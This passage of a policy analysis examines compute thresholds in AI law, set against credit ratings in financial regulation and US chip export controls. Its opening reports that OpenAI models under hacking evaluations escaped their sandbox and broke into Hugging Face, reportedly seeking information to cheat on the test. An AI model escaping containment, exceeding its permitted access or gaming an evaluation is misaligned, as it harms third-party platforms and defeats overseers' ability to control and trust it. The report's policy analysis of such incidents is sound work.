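According to IT之家, McCandlish also argued that relying on the compute line alone had left the summer's best-known AI incident outside the rules. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), they were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

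California officials confirmed that SB 53 did not require a report, but two press accounts give a different reason, and neither mentions training compute. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, which is based on an incident's severity and type. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

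McCandlish's explanation could still be partly right, because a model below the compute line would have been exempt for that reason as well. But OpenAI has not published the compute totals for the models involved, and McCandlish acknowledges that he does not know other developers' figures. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 line and also set a minimum cost, so if Wiener is right, the compute line was not the obstacle to coverage.

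Even if the legislature had set the threshold at 10^25 and changed nothing else, OpenAI would still have had no duty to report the break-in. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Governor Newsom ordered a review in September, and the state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It does not attribute the incidents to the compute line, and the recommendations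 it lists include no new compute figure.

The report instead recommends broader incident reporting, which would address the gap Snow described, and independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It also recommends giving the state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. The state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, those standards would need no compute line, though a legislature would have to keep compliance cheap if they applied to every small developer.

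### The proposal to lower the line to 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish said that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because efficient training puts more of its models between the two thresholds, and that the company considers this reasonable.

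On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, which would revise SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, reports that it lowers the line to 10^25, strengthens enforcement, treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and requires independent evaluators to work inside the companies. The Assembly's speaker is a co-author, and the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, expecting the legislature to fix some technical problems, and says it carries out the November report's recommendations and in places goes further. If the legislature also widened incident reporting, it could correct the error that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

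Sacks objects that a line of 10^25, a hundredth of what he takes the leading models to use, would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. Large companies could absorb those costs more easily, which would give them an advantage. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million, against $70 million for 10^26, so the lower line would indeed reach companies that could not afford to cross the higher one. A $500,000 compliance cost would add about 7% to the smaller bill and less than 1% to the larger.

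The main reply is that a revenue test can protect these firms. Under SB 53's version, a startup with $20 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^25 would not have to write a safety framework or send risk summaries. It would still have to issue a report when it released the model and give notice if something went badly wrong. If AB 1 keeps that test, Sacks's objection has some force against the report and notice requirements but little against the framework and summaries. Anthropic's recommendation also concerns only large developers. Mowshowitz adds that the bill's meaningful restrictions fall only on the leading laboratories, and that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage instead of protecting them.

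A revenue test is a second imperfect proxy. It misses well-funded startups with few customers. It also counts the income of affiliates, so a supermarket chain that trained a modest model with 2 × 10^25 operations would count as a large frontier developer. Lowering the compute line increases the number of companies misclassified in either way. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would avoid misclassifying the supermarket chain by counting a company as large only if it also spends $1 billion on AI.

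Lowering the threshold tenfold may not work for long either. If algorithms keep improving by a factor of three each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a little over two years. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Anthropic announced its figure would take less than 10^25 by early 2029. The distilled student in the earlier example, at 2.2 × 10^24 operations, would be below the new line from the start.

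AB 1 would also add a heavier duty, hosting evaluators inside the company, to the threshold that already triggers short incident reports. Unless the revenue test or another criterion limits that duty to a few developers, legislators may later decide that it costs too much at 10^25 and raise the threshold. Developers would then no longer have to report incidents involving models that fall below the new threshold.

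### One amendment for each legislature

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition without a new law, but the final act replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature. The Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. It agreed to consider only public comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish's announcement.

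The politics are favourable for an AI bill. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on a bill after taking office in January. Even so, if AB 1 follows the same calendar as SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect the following January, it would become law in the autumn of 2027 and apply from January 2028. That would be about nineteen months after Anthropic began recommending the lower figure.

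New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a frontier model instead of citing it, so each would have to pass its own bill to match a California amendment. If California lowered its threshold to cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that model would remain unregulated in the other two states until they amended their own laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, warns that early choices about which companies the law covers will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and two more states have now adopted California's choice of definition. The EU can change its threshold more quickly because the European Commission can amend it without a new act of the European Parliament.

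Congress could reverse a correction by California, because the Department of Technology's recommendations must follow any federal definition that fits the act's purposes. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and Congress then passed either federal proposal, both of which use 10^26, the department would have to consider recommending that the state raise its threshold back to 10^26.

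## Credit ratings: one score written into many financial rules

Decades before anyone regulated AI, American financial regulators tied many rules to a single proxy, the credit rating, and the results are well documented. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond or other debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down to D, for debt already in default. Debt graded BBB− or better is called "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk". S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the ratings business.

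### How ratings entered the law

Ratings began as a private service to investors. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred those banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Ratings became an established part of regulation in 1975, according to *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016), a brief from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began designating certain agencies as "nationally recognized" and let brokers hold less capital against bonds that those agencies rated highly. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.

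Other regulators followed. Money-market funds, which offer savers quick access to their cash, had to keep 97% of their holdings in securities with the top short-term grade. State insurance regulators used ratings to decide how much capital insurers needed. Bank regulators used them to set risk weights, which scale the capital a bank needs for each asset. A bank that needs $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans needs only a fifth as much, $1.60, for $100 of an asset with a 20% weight. In 2002 regulators lowered the capital that banks needed for highly rated securities backed by commercial mortgages.

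Some of these rules required the highest grade, while others accepted any investment grade. Using different cut-offs gives some protection against small errors. If an agency rates a security AAA when it deserves AA, only the rules that require AAA wrongly accept it. But if the security deserves a junk grade, at least ten steps below AAA, every rule wrongly accepts it. By 2010 Moody's and S&P had cut many AAA ratings to junk, according to a Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

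### From a wrong grade to forced sales

The error arose in securities built from home mortgages. A bank pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, so the top one was safe unless a large share of borrowers defaulted. The agencies usually rated the top tranche triple-A. Lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks pooled many of them into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and divided these into tranches too, with the top one again rated triple-A.

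The right grade for the new top tranche depended on how likely the pooled tranches were to fail together. In an invented example, a CDO holds 100 lower tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its own top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. The chance of that is about one in 50 million if the tranches fail independently, but one in 20 if all 100 always fail together, for example because of a nationwide fall in house prices. According to NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, CDOs of this kind had once held a variety of assets, but from 2003 they were backed mainly by subprime and similar home mortgages.

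The agencies' standards for rating mortgage securities also declined from early 2005 to mid-2007, according to a study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery that Soroushian cites. Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. Its chairman, Angelides (2010), said in *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* that Moody's had given its top grade to 42,625 residential mortgage securities from 2000 through 2007. Those it rated triple-A in 2006 were worth $869 billion, and it later downgraded 83% of them. A downgraded security can still pay out in full, and many of these may have, but grades that were so often lowered were a poor basis for rules.

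While the grades stood, they simultaneously loosened every rule that relied on them. Limits on what a bank may buy are meant to keep out risky assets, and capital requirements are meant to cover losses on any that get in. Both used ratings, so one mistaken rating let a bank buy a risky security and hold less capital against it.

Insurance against default, another possible safeguard, also depended on ratings. A bank needed to hold relatively little capital against a security guaranteed by a triple-A insurer. American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, reported in 2007 that it had sold financial institutions $379 billion of such protection to give them "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation".

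Lower capital requirements made highly rated securities more attractive, and Soroushian summarizes two studies of the effect. Stanton and Wallace examined the 2002 change to capital rules for commercial mortgage securities. Prices of highly rated ones rose relative to similar corporate bonds, but prices of lower-rated ones did not. The agencies then upgraded commercial mortgage securities much faster than comparable residential ones, whose capital rules had not changed. Kisgen and Strahan studied DBRS, an agency that received the SEC's designation in 2003. Afterwards, securities gained value if DBRS rated them higher than its rivals did and the higher rating eased a regulatory requirement.

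The reversal began in July 2007, when Moody's started its mass downgrades. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 8,000 mortgage securities and CDOs. When a security's risk weight rose from 20% to 100%, the bank holding it needed five times as much capital for it. The bank could raise money or sell, and many other holders faced the same choice at the same time. Their sales drove prices down, which caused losses for investors who had kept their securities. By early 2009 financial institutions had written off more than half a trillion dollars, including over $200 billion on severely downgraded CDOs. The agencies also downgraded AIG, which weakened the protection it had sold, and the government rescued the company before its rating could fall to junk.

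The mass downgrades helped cause the collapse of the market for subprime mortgage securities and triggered sales of assets that had lost their investment grade, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Mortgage defaults would have cost investors money under any rules, but because so many rules used the same grades, the downgrades forced many holders to respond at once.

### Partnoy's argument and its rivals

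Because so many rules were tied to ratings, a wrong rating did damage in many places. Frank Partnoy, a law professor who has criticized the rating agencies since the 1990s, argues that tying rules to ratings also helps explain why the ratings were wrong.

The older theory was that agencies had to rate accurately to keep their business, because if one misjudged too many bonds, investors would stop trusting it and issuers would stop paying for its ratings. Partnoy (2009), in *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, told the SEC that writing ratings into rules had removed this pressure. When rules require a rating, issuers must buy one even if nobody believes it. Agencies are then selling what he calls "regulatory licenses", and they lose little by being wrong. Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, had warned in 1995 that issuers would end up paying for "a license from a government".

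Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, adds that rating was a small and relatively unprofitable business before regulators relied on it, but by 2015 Moody's had an operating margin of 42%. Defenders of the agencies reply that lower-rated debt does default more often, so ratings carry information. Partnoy counters that anyone who followed market prices and the news could publish grades with the same property. He notes that prices of insurance against default reflected new information significantly faster than ratings did.

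The DBRS study supports part of this argument, since it found that an agency's legal status made its high ratings more valuable. It does not show that agencies without that status would have judged mortgages any better. The rules had relied on ratings of corporate bonds for decades without a comparable collapse, so something about mortgage securities must have gone wrong as well.

One possible explanation is that issuers paid for the ratings, so a strict agency risked losing business to a lenient one. According to a 2010 Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee statement by Senator Carl Levin, the three largest agencies' combined revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex instruments. The incentive to be lenient would exist wherever investors trust ratings, even if no law relied on them, but legal reliance strengthens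 it by guaranteeing customers.

Bad forecasts are another explanation. Witt (2010), a former Moody's manager, told the commission that almost every major participant in the markets had failed to see the size of the housing bubble. An honest agency with the same forecast would have made much the same mistake. But bad forecasts only partly explain the failure. Angelides pointed out that house prices had fallen just 4% from their peak when the mass downgrades began, so the ratings had flaws beyond a failure to predict a crash.

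Demand for triple-A securities also came from sources other than regulation. Partnoy claimed in *The Role of Ratings* that nobody could have created or sold the instruments at the center of the crisis without overdependence on ratings, both in the law and in investors' habits. But foreign investors, who wanted assets almost as safe as US government bonds, also bought heavily.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". It also blamed collapsing lending standards, heavy short-term borrowing, unregulated derivatives and regulators who did not use the powers they had. Four of its members dissented. Writing ratings into many rules was therefore one cause among several. It most clearly helped spread the error. The issuers' payments, the models and the housing bubble better explain how the error arose.

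### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave each federal agency a year to find every rule that relied on credit ratings and required the agency to substitute other standards of creditworthiness. The Federal Reserve found 46 instances in its own rules, according to UNSW's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*.

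Regulators replaced credit ratings with several different methods. They wrote definitions for firms to apply themselves, supplied formulas, or hired outsiders to assess the risk. State insurance regulators, whom the act did not bind, had already begun a similar change in 2009.

| Rule | What a high rating used to do | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities a bank may buy | Made them eligible | The bank's own finding that the issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay |
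| Bank capital for mortgage securities and similar products | Reduced it | A formula using the loans' risk, late payments and the tranche's position |
| Securities a money-market fund may buy | Made them eligible | The fund board's finding of "minimal credit risks" |
| Insurers' capital for mortgage securities | Reduced it | An outside estimate of the security's value, compared with its value in the insurer's accounts |

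Each replacement had a weakness, as Soroushian explains. Firms that apply a definition themselves have a reason to overstate the quality of what they hold. The formula for mortgage securities raises the capital requirement only after borrowers have missed payments. The Basel II international standard had sorted corporate bonds into four levels of risk, but the American version of its successor has only one, so a bank needs as much capital for a very safe bond as for a riskier one that pays more. For loans to foreign governments, regulators adopted country scores from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, although the OECD warns that the scores do not measure the risk of lending to governments.

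The work was also slow and incomplete. The SEC removed ratings from Regulation M, which limits trading around new securities offerings, only in 2023. Partnoy found that federal loans for highway and water projects still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies, and that the Federal Communications Commission had added a BBB− requirement in 2016. Section 939A did not apply to state law, foreign rules or investors' own guidelines. CalPERS, California's large public pension fund, increased its reliance on the three main agencies in 2015. Mollengarden sees a mismatch in the act itself, because Congress concluded that investors trusted ratings too much but responded by requiring regulators to delete references to ratings from their rules.

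Partnoy considers bank regulators the best example of success because they also taught banks how to assess bonds themselves. Banks may still consult ratings, but they must weigh and record other evidence.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, whom Partnoy cites, found that after the act, ratings were lower and gave more false warnings, and downgrades carried less information. If legal reliance had made the agencies careless, removing it should have improved their work instead. But this is a weak test of Partnoy's theory, because many of the licenses remained and the act also tightened supervision of the agencies.

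### What happened when insurers' regulators dropped ratings

The insurance reform shows how a replacement for credit ratings can go wrong. State regulators hired PIMCO, an asset manager, to estimate the value of each residential mortgage security, and later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial ones. An insurer's capital requirement then depended on how that estimate compared with the value the insurer had recorded in its accounts.

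Suppose an insurer bought a bond for $100 and has since written it down to $60. If the model also values the bond at $60, the insurer expects no further loss and has to hold very little capital against it, even if the agencies rate the bond as junk. But $60 is an average over good and bad outcomes. If the bond turns out to be worth $30, the insurer loses another $30 with almost no capital set aside for it, even though capital requirements exist to cover such unexpected losses.

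Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that the reform effectively eliminated capital requirements for mortgage securities without government backing, and reduced insurers' requirements by more than $18 billion at the time. By 2015 mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield (riskier) assets in insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had become less likely to sell old, poorly rated ones. The published version of the paper compares these securities with other downgraded assets, which were still under the old rules. Insurers were much more likely to keep the mortgage securities, especially if they were short of money. The researchers could attribute this behavior to the capital rules because the capital charge jumps at certain cut-offs.

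Keeping downgraded securities was useful during the panic, when forced sales were spreading losses from one firm to another, but it is harder to defend in 2015, long after the panic. Still, the flaw affected only insurers' treatment of one class of assets. Before 2008, a wrong rating had loosened the rules for insurers, banks and money-market funds alike. By 2015, banks and money-market funds used other tests, so the insurers' formula did not loosen their rules.

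### How far the comparison with training compute holds

AI laws use training compute much as financial rules used credit ratings. Legislators copied the threshold of 10^26 operations from law to law, as regulators had copied rating grades. In both cases, the threshold stayed the same while its meaning changed, because the rating agencies' standards fell and AI training methods improved. Sharing a threshold also means that duties that should back each other up fail together. A misrated mortgage security avoided both the purchase limits and the full capital charge, much as a dangerous model below California's threshold is exempt from both the safety framework and incident reporting.

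The corruption that Partnoy describes has no close parallel in AI. Agencies sold ratings to the companies that needed them and could defend a generous rating as an opinion. Training compute is a physical quantity. Nobody sells the measurement, and the amount stays the same however many laws refer to it. Developers do calculate their own totals, but one that reports too low a figure has misstated a fact. To stay below the threshold lawfully, a developer has to use less compute. If better methods make up the difference, the model can still be dangerous even though the reported figure is accurate.

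A sudden chain of failures is also less likely with a compute threshold. Rating agencies could change thousands of grades in a day, and holders of the securities had to respond. A finished model's compute total doesn't change unless someone trains it further, and AI companies don't hold one another's models as reserves against losses. But because the total doesn't reflect new evidence, the law still doesn't cover a model below the threshold if researchers discover that it is dangerous. A rating agency that discovered its mistake could at least downgrade the security.

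Over 35 years, from 1975 to 2010, ratings spread into contracts and investment guidelines that section 939A did not cover. The 10^26 threshold is only three years old. If insurers, investors or corporate buyers start writing it into their contracts, those contracts will keep the old number after a legislature changes it.

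## Chip export controls: products designed to fall just under the limit

The United States also regulates computing power before anyone trains a model, by restricting which chips companies may sell abroad. These controls set limits on hardware measures, such as how many operations a chip can perform each second. Manufacturers choose those figures when they design a chip, so they can aim just below a limit. Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, did this at least four times in the two years after October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, can change them without a vote in Congress and has done so repeatedly.

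### Computer exports in the 1990s

An older set of controls covered whole computers, because a powerful machine could help a foreign government design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its design. From 1996, sellers needed a license to export computers rated above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, Russia and certain other countries, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

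Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so powerful that the government restricted its export. Congress had also made part of the system harder to adjust with a 1997 law that required exporters to notify the government before selling certain countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and that let the president raise that figure only after a 180-day wait. By January 2002 the government had raised the licensing limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, which amounts to doubling about every 15 months.

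Raising the limit did little harm to the controls' purpose of preserving an advantage over rivals, because a computer that any shop in Asia stocked gave nobody an advantage. Clusters were a harder problem, because a buyer who could not get one large machine could link many small ones, each below the limit. In 2006 the government switched to a measure that counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers, and set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. The limit had risen to 70 trillion by the time of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). AI chips mostly calculate with much shorter numbers, so controlling them required a new measure.

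### The two-part test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created that measure, with the aim of keeping advanced chips from China's military and surveillance programs. It set up a new category of controlled chips, numbered 3A090. A chip belonged to the category only if it met two conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800; and
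- the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

A chip's processing score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips are faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels out the difference. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 either way.

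The bureau included the data speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend time waiting. The A100's main link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and its score is 4% above the processing limit, so the bureau probably set both limits with that chip in mind.

Companies needed a license to sell a chip in this category to China, and the bureau would presume that it should refuse. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the category included any chip that a user could program to reach the data speed, so Nvidia could not avoid the control with a software setting. Within weeks, it instead offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links permanently limited to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023, it limited its newer H100 in the same way and called the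 result the H800.

The table compares these chips, and two that Nvidia designed later, with the export limits. It uses the 2022 limits for the A100 and H100, and the limits in force when Nvidia offered each chip for the rest. The scores come from applying the bureau's formula to the chips' specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Limit in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
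| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2022: 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2022: 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Not controlled |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 2022: 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Controlled |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 2022: 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Not controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2023: 2,400 for a chip of its density | Not controlled |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | No special link | 2023: 4,800 for chips not meant for data centers | Not controlled |

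The H800 had more than three times the processing score that the bureau considered dangerous, yet Nvidia could sell it to China freely because the rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits. Under such a rule, a manufacturer can lower whichever quantity its customers will miss less and leave the other as high as it likes.

Customers could work around the H800's slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using code written to keep the chips computing while data moved between them. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time.

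The 2022 rule also used category 3A090 to restrict computers containing such chips, software and technology for making them, and certain chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's change therefore kept the A800 outside these restrictions too. Two other controls did not depend on the category and still provided some protection. An exporter that knew its chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer needed a license, and the rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations by name.

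### What the 2023 revision closed

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control on their processing scores alone. It also added paragraphs to nine other product categories that pointed to the same limits. The correction applied to every rule that cited category 3A090, as the error had a year earlier. By contrast, three state legislatures would each have to amend their own copy of the 10^26 line.

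The revision renamed the processing score "total processing performance", or TPP, and clarified how to calculate it, because companies had found more than one way to read the original:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the rule uses its highest score.

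The bureau added performance density to deal with clusters of smaller chips. If a manufacturer cut the H100's design into quarters, each small chip would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, and a buyer could get the original performance by ordering four. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, far too high to avoid the controls. To bring the density below 1.6, where the TPP limit is 4,800, the manufacturer would have to spread each quarter over about 2,470 square millimeters, three times the area of a whole H100. Padding the chip with cheap, older silicon would not help, because the bureau counts only the area of logic made with modern transistors.

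For data-center chips going to China, the revision combined the two measures as follows:

| Performance density | License required, with refusal presumed | Advance notice to the bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | TPP of 4,800 or more | None |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 |
| 3.2 to 5.92 | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 to 4,800 |
| 5.92 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more | None; a license applies instead |

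A manufacturer could no longer offset a very high score on one measure with a low score on the other. The rule also set a lighter requirement for less powerful chips, under which an exporter gave notice and waited 25 days while the bureau and other agencies reviewed the sale.

### The H20 and the gaming card

Nvidia designed its next Chinese chip, the H20, to fall below the limit for the lighter duty as well. At the H20's density of about 2.9, a chip needed no notice if its TPP was below 2,400, and Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP of 2,368. The notice would have been easy to write, but agencies could have used the 25 days to block the sale. Companies may therefore avoid even an easy duty if it gives the regulator a chance to refuse.

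The RTX 4090 D relied on a different exemption. The 2023 rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia disabled part of the card and sold it in China as the 4090 D, with a TPP of 4,707. At its density of almost 8, the 4090 D would have needed a license if Nvidia had sold it for data centers. The bureau had added the intended market as another proxy to spare gamers a rule aimed at AI developers, but buyers can still put gaming cards in a data center.

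Both products were within 2% of a limit, but that alone does not show that the limits failed. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so a Chinese developer would have needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in raw calculation. The 2023 limits substantially reduced the performance available for training, which the 2022 limits had not done.

The limits worked less well for inference, where chips often spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Neither TPP nor density includes memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. As developers began to rely on models that reason at length before answering, a chip that was mediocre for training but good for inference became more valuable.

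In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license after all to sell the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory or link speeds. This kind of rule, called a designation, covers a named product that falls below the threshold. Nvidia estimated it would lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments. Designation let the government act without first devising a new formula, but Nvidia had followed the published limits and received no warning before it built its stock. That summer the government agreed to issue licenses.

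### A limit drawn around existing chips

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the government's policy further. It kept the license requirement for exports to China, but the bureau now judges each application on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, which the bureau had kept from China since 2022.

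The bureau also made the new limits harder to exploit. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out can qualify, so a manufacturer gains nothing by designing a new one to fit. A chip must be below both limits, and a low figure on one can't make up for exceeding the other. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.

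Inspectors can test a chip in a laboratory, but they have no equivalent test for AI laws based on training compute, because the training run has ended by the time they arrive.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and a line that could move

A year before that relaxation, the Biden administration, in its last days, tried to extend export controls from chips to the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced licensing for the export of a model's weights, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model. The license requirement would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the figure from the 2023 executive order, unless the developer had published the weights.

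The same threshold triggered security conditions. Companies based in the United States or a close ally could have kept such weights in other countries without an individual license if they protected the weights in specified ways. The rule also covered advanced chips almost everywhere, and data-center operators who wanted a general permission to import them had to meet separate security standards. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15, 2025, as the date for most requirements and January 15, 2026, for the data-center security standards.

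Unlike the state laws, the rule could adjust without a vote. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone could download. For example, if the best open-weight model had been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a less capable closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed no license, even though it was above the 10^26 line.

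This adjustment makes sense for export controls, because stopping an American company from sending its weights abroad achieves little if a foreign government can download a better model. It would make less sense for incident reports or safety tests, because a state that used the same moving threshold for them would excuse developers just as dangerous capabilities became widespread. The adjustment could exempt models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it could not extend the control to a powerful model trained with fewer. Any single developer, including a Chinese one, could have loosened the control for everyone by publishing a strong enough model.

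The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners and allies. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Those countries faced caps on advanced chip imports, generally equal to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027.

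These complaints were mostly about chips and the ranking of countries, but the government also gave up the control on model weights, which was in the same rule. Putting both duties in one rule thus made them dependent in another way, because opposition to one ended both. The government did not formally remove the category for model weights until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied during the eighteen months in between. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that exporters still needed licenses for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were bound, because that duty predated the rule.

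### Three numbers in the Treasury's investment rule

The Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese technology, by contrast, sets a separate training-compute threshold for each duty. Under the rule, which has applied since January 2025, an American investing in a Chinese AI developer must notify the Treasury if the company's system took more than 10^23 operations to train. The rule bans the investment above 10^25, or above 10^24 if the developer trained the system mainly on biological sequence data. It also bans investment in systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, whatever their training compute.

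The hundredfold gap between the thresholds for notice and for a ban allows for some error. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, falls between the two. An American fund making a covered investment in such a developer would have to tell the Treasury but could go ahead, unless the intended use triggered the ban. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train today, better methods might cut that to a tenth in a few years. The compute-based ban would then no longer apply, but the Treasury would still learn of the investment and could reconsider the limit. Under the state AI laws, a model that drops below 10^26 escapes the light duties as well as the heavy ones.

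A low threshold for notices covers many harmless companies. At Heim and Koessler's rough prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which a small startup can afford. But companies at that threshold only have to file a notice. All three thresholds still measure training compute, so each can miss a model that gets its abilities from distillation or long reasoning.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

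Despite limits on selling chips to China, a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a third country, such as at a data center in Malaysia. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the U.S. government had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

A rule in force since November 19, 2026, narrows this gap by regulating the shipment of the chips to the data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its aim as bringing remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments. Under the rule, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or computers containing them, if it knows that both of these things are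 true:

- the chips will be used in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in total; and
- that computing power is for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

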